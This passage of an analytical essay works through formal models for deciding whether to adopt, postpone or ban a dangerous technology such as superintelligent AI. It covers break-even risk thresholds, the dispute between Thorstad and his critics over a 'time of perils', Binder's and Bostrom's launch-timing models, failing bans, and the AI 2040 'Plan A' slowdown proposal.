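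Even a small r can overturn the earlier result. When a safe future was worth a million times as much as the restrained path, a q of 1 percent gave a threshold of 99.99 percent. If r, the chance that the restrained path becomes equally safe, is also 1 percent, the threshold drops to 90 percent when the technology makes life ten times better, and to about zero when it makes life no better.

The choice then depends mainly on two chances of reaching safety: q, the chance with the technology if we survive its introduction, and r, the chance without it. If the technology carries a one-time risk of 20 percent and doesn't affect the quality of life, q must be at least a quarter larger than r to justify adopting it. If r is above 80 percent, no q is high enough, because q can't exceed 100 percent.

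The possibility of an enormous future favors neither adopting nor forgoing the technology, since L is the same for both. It supports adoption only if civilization needs the technology to reach that future. Wiser institutions would raise both q and r, while a guardian AI would raise only q if forgoing AI ruled one out. r also depends on whether people would keep forgoing the technology, since the danger would return if a ban broke down.

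A very stable future could also be a terrible one. If b is the chance that the technology leads to a tyranny that would last as long as the safe future and be as bad as that future would be good, then q − b replaces q in the formula. With q at 50 percent, r at 5 percent and b at 20 percent, the threshold for equally good lives falls from 90 to 83 percent. If b is as large as q, the technology isn't worth any risk. The restrained path could also lead to tyranny, in which case r would need the same correction.

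### Any chance of safety, or a well-supported one?

A dispute over the value of preventing catastrophes also concerns how much a small chance of safety should count. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticizes a calculation by Bostrom in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad answers that this apparently tiny change requires a remarkably safe world. A civilization with a constant risk has even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years only if that risk is no more than about two in a million per century. (Thorstad's figure is 1.6 in a million, but his formula gives 1.8.) Many of his opponents put this century's risk about 100,000 times higher.

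*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Eevee and Thorstad 2023) brought the argument to the EA Forum, where several readers questioned its assumption of constant risk. Dan Keys preferred to divide the future into two stages. In his example, humanity has a 1 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years, and after that a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a billion. Raising the 1 percent to 1.01 percent would then achieve Bostrom's improvement. Joe Benton modeled ten dangerous centuries followed by a much safer period. He divided the result by 20 because he was unsure of the model, and still found that a tiny reduction in risk was worth a great many lives.

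Someone can believe that this century is dangerous and still give civilization a meaningful chance of lasting a very long time. Suppose they are 99 percent confident that the risk will be 20 percent in every century, and think there is a 1 percent chance that it will be one in 100 million per century. Their estimate of the risk this century is 19.8 percent, but they should also give civilization a 0.9 percent chance of lasting a billion years. Thorstad's figure of two in a million per century applies only to someone who is certain that the risk is constant and knows what it is.

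Thorstad replied that although models make a view clear, "assignments of probability are not arguments, but rather statements in need of argument". He wanted reasons for expecting the hazard to fall.

The same disagreement came up in the comments on a forum summary of Thorstad's paper, mainly between the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and a commenter called titotal. Cotton-Barratt thought Thorstad's conclusions required certainty that there is no time of perils, but that Thorstad had at most shown that one is unlikely. He applied Weitzman's principle to the hazard rate. Titotal answered that Thorstad's two conditions, a short period of peril and a very large fall in risk, were both highly uncertain. Cotton-Barratt thought this uncertainty was enough to support acting on the possibility that they hold.

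Titotal asked why society couldn't settle at a low but significant risk, such as 1 percent. Cotton-Barratt agreed that it could, and that the future would not be very large if it did. But he argued that someone who cares about the total number of good lives should ask whether society has any chance of reaching a much safer state, even if it's unlikely to. If such a state is within reach, people will presumably look for it, and he found it hard to see how anyone could be confident that they would fail.

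Cotton-Barratt and Titotal also disagreed about what kind of danger AI is. Cotton-Barratt compared it to the risk of falling overboard while putting up a sail, which a crew has to do only once. In his example, the attempt carries a 50 percent risk and comes at an unknown time. His assumptions imply a risk of about 17 percent in the next century, 1.3 percent in the tenth and 0.02 percent in the hundredth, given survival until then. A one-time danger with an unknown date can therefore look like a hazard that fades slowly. Titotal thought the metaphor obscured the real question, because nuclear weapons had become a permanent risk and later inventions could do the same.

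Cotton-Barratt's argument is strong against the claim that preventing catastrophes has little value, because that claim is justified only if we are nearly certain that risk will stay high. It is much weaker as a reason to adopt a dangerous technology. People who forgo the technology can also search for safe arrangements, so both paths offer some chance of safety. We then have to judge which chance is larger, and for that we need the evidence Thorstad asks for.

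In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) suggests that some space settlements would cut off all communication, partly for fear of hostile AI and other dangers that can spread as information. Only a few would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. Titotal doubted that distance within the solar system would protect settlements from a hostile AI. But if Rendall is right, his argument raises r as well as q, unless people need the dangerous technology to settle space.

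### Tiny credences in vast values

Many people distrust arguments in which a small probability of an enormous gain outweighs everything else. Thorstad conceded in a forum comment that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils would often make reducing risk astronomically valuable. His strategy is to lower the estimated value one consideration at a time. Giving the time of perils a probability of one in 100,000 divides the estimate by 100,000, and doubts about the ethical theory, or about whether the future will be good, reduce it further.

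Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that Thorstad's corrections are far too small to matter when there could be 10^52 future people. But by the same logic, even a credence of one in a trillion trillion in such a future would be too large to ignore, since it would leave 10^28 people in expectation. Some philosophers take such results as a reason to reject expected-value reasoning. *High risk, low reward* mentions this worry, known as fanaticism, and cites Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith, who both defend ignoring sufficiently small probabilities.

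The natural reply is that the credences in this debate are often not small. Hardly anyone would ignore a 10 percent chance of losing their house, and a q of 10 percent would still count under a rule that ignored probabilities below one in a million. If the one-time risk is 20 percent, a q of 10 percent gives an 8 percent chance of a safe future.

This reply defends a moderate gamble, but not the extreme thresholds. The chance of reaching the safe future is q(1 − p), which is one in a million when q is 1 percent and p is 99.99 percent. So a person can have an ordinary credence in the model and still face a tiny chance of success. If they ignored chances below one in a thousand, the highest risk they could accept when q is 1 percent would be 90 percent.

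The objection also has less force when both paths have a reasonable chance of reaching safety. With q at 50 percent, r at 5 percent and equally good lives, the threshold is about 90 percent whether a safe civilization lasts a million centuries or a billion. At that threshold each path has a 5 percent chance of reaching safety, so no tiny probability is involved. If q were one in 10,000 and r one in a million, the threshold would be 99 percent and the objection would apply in full. Someone who ignored both of those chances would compare only the futures that never become safe. In the running example, those futures are worth 45v0 with the technology and 1,000v0 without it, so that person should forgo the technology.

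Averaging also includes only the models that somebody has thought of. Thorstad argues that since earlier estimates missed at least three important factors, others are probably still missing. Such an omission is most likely to reverse the decision when q and r are close. If the one-time risk is 20 percent, r is 40 percent and the lives are equally good, a q of 55 percent favors adopting the technology and a q of 45 percent favors forgoing it, and few people could defend choosing one of those values of q over the other.

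## What if the technology is only postponed, or a ban fails?

The comparison so far has been between adopting a dangerous technology now and forgoing it forever. If people could instead adopt it later, when it is safer, adopting it now might be a mistake even if it is better than never adopting it. For example, a patient who will die without surgery can reasonably accept a 20 percent chance of dying in the operation, but not if they can wait a month for a surgeon who loses only 1 percent of patients.

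### When to stop waiting

Binder's 2021 model is about this choice. Civilization faces a yearly background hazard h0 until somebody launches a superintelligent AI. The launch carries a one-time risk p of extinction, and each year of safety research before the launch cuts p by a share λ (lambda). If the launch succeeds, humanity achieves its full potential, which Binder assumes is worth so much that nothing before it counts. The aim is therefore to maximize the chance of a successful launch.

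Waiting one more year lowers the launch risk by λp. It also exposes civilization to another year of other dangers, which costs h0 × (1 − p), because a catastrophe in that year makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the cost, so people should launch once the risk has fallen to

p = h0/(h0 + λ).

If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the technology's risk falls at a rate λ of 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches about 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, this takes 30 years. Waiting that long raises the chance of success from 80 to 96 percent, even with a 3 percent chance that something else ends civilization in the meantime. In this model, waiting a little longer is better than launching at 2 percent risk, although even a launch at 99 percent risk is better than never launching.

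The formula changes slightly if life before the launch also has value. Each year of waiting then brings some ordinary value too, and the threshold becomes

p* × h0/(h0 + λ),

where p* is the break-even probability from the comparison with "never". If safety never improves, λ is zero and the threshold is p* again. The earlier comparison is therefore the special case in which waiting achieves nothing.

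In the worked case where the technology makes each century ten times better, p* is 90 percent and h0 is 0.001 percent a year. If safety research cuts the technology's risk by 10 percent a year, people should wait until that risk falls to 0.009 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that would take 77 years, and the total risk from all other dangers over that time would be less than 0.1 percent.

A government that fears for its own survival should launch much sooner. If it puts the risk to its survival at 1 percent a year, it should launch once the risk from launching falls to about 9 percent, instead of 1. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire, by lowering the risk to a level that a selfish government accepts but humanity should not. Publishing does harm only if something else, such as a treaty, would have held the government back for longer. Otherwise, in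 Binder's model, the government would have launched once the risk fell to 9 percent, so a technique that cuts the risk from 15 to 5 percent makes the world safer even if the government then launches at once.

Competition can take away the option to wait. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that standard investment theory predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are accelerating their AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in global catastrophe. Tan models the race as a game in which each side tries to move first. A country that waits gets the safer launch only if its rivals wait too.

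A pause is also less attractive if the danger recurs with every year of use. Houlden (2024) added a six-month pause to Jones's first model, for an AI that raises growth to 30 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The pause cut the yearly risk to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In the best case, it made the future about 3 percent more valuable. But it helped only if extra wealth kept much of its value as people got richer, and if either the discount rate was low or the pause made the larger cut in risk. Otherwise, it did slight harm by delaying growth.

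### What a delay costs people now alive

A delay of far more than 77 years can be worthwhile if all it loses is time. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. He still concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years uses up only about 1 percent of the time available.

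The percentage point has to be a net reduction, after counting the danger of the wait. Suppose a delay would cut the launch risk from 20 to 19 percent. That improvement would justify waiting up to about 12 years if the background hazard were 0.1 percent a year, or about 1,200 years if it were 0.001 percent.

Bostrom added that speed matters more to someone who cares only about existing people, since they could die of old age before the benefits arrive. His 2026 paper works out how much more. The timing model there has the same form as Binder's, with the death rate of individuals in place of the hazard to civilization. With his earlier figures, that rate is 2.5 percent a year before a launch (40 more years on average) and about 0.07 percent after a successful one. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

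(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r),

where m0 and m1 are the two death rates and r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines (about 0.105 for a fall of 10 percent a year). The table combines these thresholds with the waiting times from Bostrom's paper.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | None |
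| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

(One entry differs from Bostrom's table, which gives 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year. His formula gives 31.4.)

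The longest waits are justified only when the risk starts high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves slowly, many people die before waiting reduces the risk much, so the technology should be launched while the risk is still high. If safety improves very fast, the risk soon falls low enough to launch.

For the same technology, the best delay can be much longer for civilization than for existing people. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, existing people do best to wait eight months, while a civilization with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year should wait about 30 years. In the model, everyone has the same death rate of 2.5 percent a year, so more than half of existing people would die during those 30 years. At the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, roughly a quarter would die. In the model, the 30-year wait would cut the average life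 expectancy of existing people from about 1,120 years to about 680, but raise civilization's chance of a successful launch from 80 to 96 percent.

Existing people would also disagree about when to launch. By the same formula, someone with ten years left should want a launch once the risk falls to 48 percent, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to 13 percent. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, so a policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would also favor launching sooner. A cure for aging that did not depend on superintelligence would favor launching later. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, he estimates, a 50-year postponement would be no worse for them than a delay of less than ten years at current death rates.

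Discounting makes existing people more patient in this model, because it shrinks the value of the centuries they hope to gain. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year and no progress on safety, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97 to 44 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately.

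Bostrom expects safety to improve in a burst once researchers can study a finished system instead of its predecessors, and then more slowly. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for about the first four months, at 25 percent for the next year, at 5 percent for five more years and at 2 percent after that. The best pause before launch is then about four months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more.

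Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the assumed phases ends, so the durations largely reflect the schedule he chose. His more general advice is to develop the technology quickly and pause just before using it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That is good advice for existing people if the burst of progress is real and the developers can stop at that point. It doesn't directly apply to future generations, for whom even the slow progress of the later phases could be worth waiting for.

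### When a ban breaks down

A ban can fail, so choosing "never" may still lead to "later". Let b now be the rate at which the ban breaks down, and p′ the one-time risk when the technology arrives after that. Rates are again per century. As in Binder's model, suppose that the safe future after a successful launch is worth so much that only the chance of reaching it matters.

While the ban holds, civilization faces the other dangers at a rate of h0. The chance that the ban breaks down before one of them ends civilization is b/(h0 + b). Civilization then survives the arrival of the technology with probability 1 − p′. Adopting the technology today succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the break-even risk is

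p* = 1 − (1 − p′) × b/(h0 + b).

If the ban lasts one century on average, b is 1. With h0 at 0.01 and p′ at 5 percent, p* is about 6 percent. If the ban never failed, p* would be 100 percent, because civilization could never reach the safe future without the technology.

| Average life of the ban | p* if p′ = 5% | p* if p′ = 20% | p* if p′ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 centuries | 91.4% | 92.7% | 95.5% |
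| 100 centuries | 52.5% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 centuries | 13.6% | 27.3% | 54.5% |
| 1 century | 5.9% | 20.8% | 50.5% |
| 1 decade | 5.1% | 20.1% | 50.0% |

For a ban that lasts a century or less, p* is almost the same as p′, so the choice depends on whether the technology would be safer when the ban fails than it is today. Suppose today's risk is 20 percent and the ban lasts a century on average. If safety research brings the risk down to 5 percent by the time the ban fails, the ban gives civilization a 94 percent chance of reaching the safe future, compared with 80 percent for adopting now. If the ban instead ends in a reckless race with a 50 percent risk, the chance is just under 50 percent, and adopting now is much better. The ban is better only if p′ is below about 19 percent.

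When the safe future is good but not overwhelmingly so, the break-even risk is a weighted average:

p* = (h0 × P + b × p′)/(h0 + b),

where P is the break-even probability under a permanent ban. In the worked case with R = 10, P is 90 percent and h0 is 0.001. A ban that lasts one century on average, followed by a 5 percent risk, lowers the threshold to 5.1 percent. Even a ban that lasts 1,000 centuries on average would lower it to about 48 percent.

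The average also shows that if the technology is exactly as dangerous after the ban as before it, adopting now is better whenever p is below P, just as it would be if the ban were permanent. A breakdown by itself reduces the difference in value between adopting now and banning, but doesn't change which is better.

The same is true of a standing hazard. With a 20 percent risk that recurs every century, the technology was worth about 45v0 and a permanent ban 1,000v0. If the ban lasts a century on average and the danger is unchanged afterward, the ban is worth about 46v0. It is still the right choice, but only by about the value of one ordinary century.

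A ban could make the later launch more dangerous in several ways. Bostrom warns that computer hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended. Development could move underground or to less cooperative countries, or an exemption for national security could shift it to the military. Strong enforcement might push the world toward totalitarianism, which would be a danger even if the ban held.

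A delay could also become permanent by accident. Decision-makers might postpone the launch each time its date came around, or each new generation might have its own reasons to wait. In the Binder example, where waiting 30 years raised the chance of success from 80 to 96 percent, the delay is not worthwhile if the chance that it never ends is more than about 17 percent. That limit assumes that only the future after a launch has value. Someone who also valued life without the technology could accept a higher chance of permanent delay.

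### Two proposals for AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no end date, but the proposal is closer to an open-ended postponement than to relinquishment. As Bostrom notes, they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a long delay and perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

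Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if anybody built it soon. At a risk that high, the case for waiting hardly depends on ethics. Even in Bostrom's model for existing people, the best choice is to wait about 15 years if the risk is 95 percent and falls by a tenth a year. If today's risk is 95 percent, a ban is worth having even if it fails after a century, as long as the risk is at least slightly lower by then. People who put today's risk at 20 percent have more to lose from a ban that ends badly.

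The danger of a bad ending is central to *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, which the group recommends rather than predicts, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They temporarily halt the training of new models, inspect each other's data centers, and then let AI advance slowly while researchers work on safety. In Axios's *First look* at the proposal, Kokotajlo said the delay would give society more time to prepare.

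The group calls this Plan A, and it calls a complete, lasting halt Plan S. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, its members sympathize with Plan S but think that even a well-run version would plausibly collapse "within a decade or so into another dangerous race". They would prefer Plan S if they expected the agreement to be stable and saw little safety benefit in building more capable AI early on.

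Scott Alexander's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives several reasons not to wait too long. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country might hide about 1.5 percent of its AI chips, which the group estimates could produce a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so eventually a small laboratory could do what now takes an enormous data center. Alexander adds Binder's point that the risk from AI falls during a delay while the risk from everything else accumulates, and concludes that the delay should last decades, not centuries.

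A calculation shows when a shorter delay is better. Suppose that an agreement can collapse at any time and lasts 30 years on average, roughly as long as the START treaties. The risk of launching is 20 percent today and falls at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year while the agreement holds. The two plans are to launch after ten years, when the risk is about 7 percent, or after thirty, when it is 1 percent. If the agreement collapses before the launch, a race follows with the risk shown in the left column. The other columns give the total chance of catastrophe, leaving out dangers other than AI.

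| Risk after a collapse | Launch now | Ten-year plan | Thirty-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 13% |
| 40% | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| 60% | 20% | 22% | 38% |

The thirty-year plan is better than the ten-year plan only if the risk after the agreement collapses is below about 14 percent. Launching after thirty years would be much safer, but the agreement has only a 37 percent chance of lasting that long. The ten-year plan is better than launching now unless the risk after a collapse exceeds 52 percent, or 27 percent if agreements last only a decade on average.

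Plan A could make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous, because it calls for building more data centers to speed up safety research. If the agreement broke down and the data centers survived, the race would start with far more computing power. To prevent this, the scenario puts China's new data centers in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival country could easily seize them, so the owner would destroy the chips first. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the construction makes sense only if this threat and the inspections are both reliable, and if building quickly brings large benefits. If those conditions don't hold, a complete halt could leave the world safer when the agreement failed.

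The slowdown would also forgo fewer benefits than a halt. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, the economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year. If that forecast is right, people would get much of the technology's benefit while they waited, and a longer delay would be easier to justify than in models where all the benefits arrive at launch.
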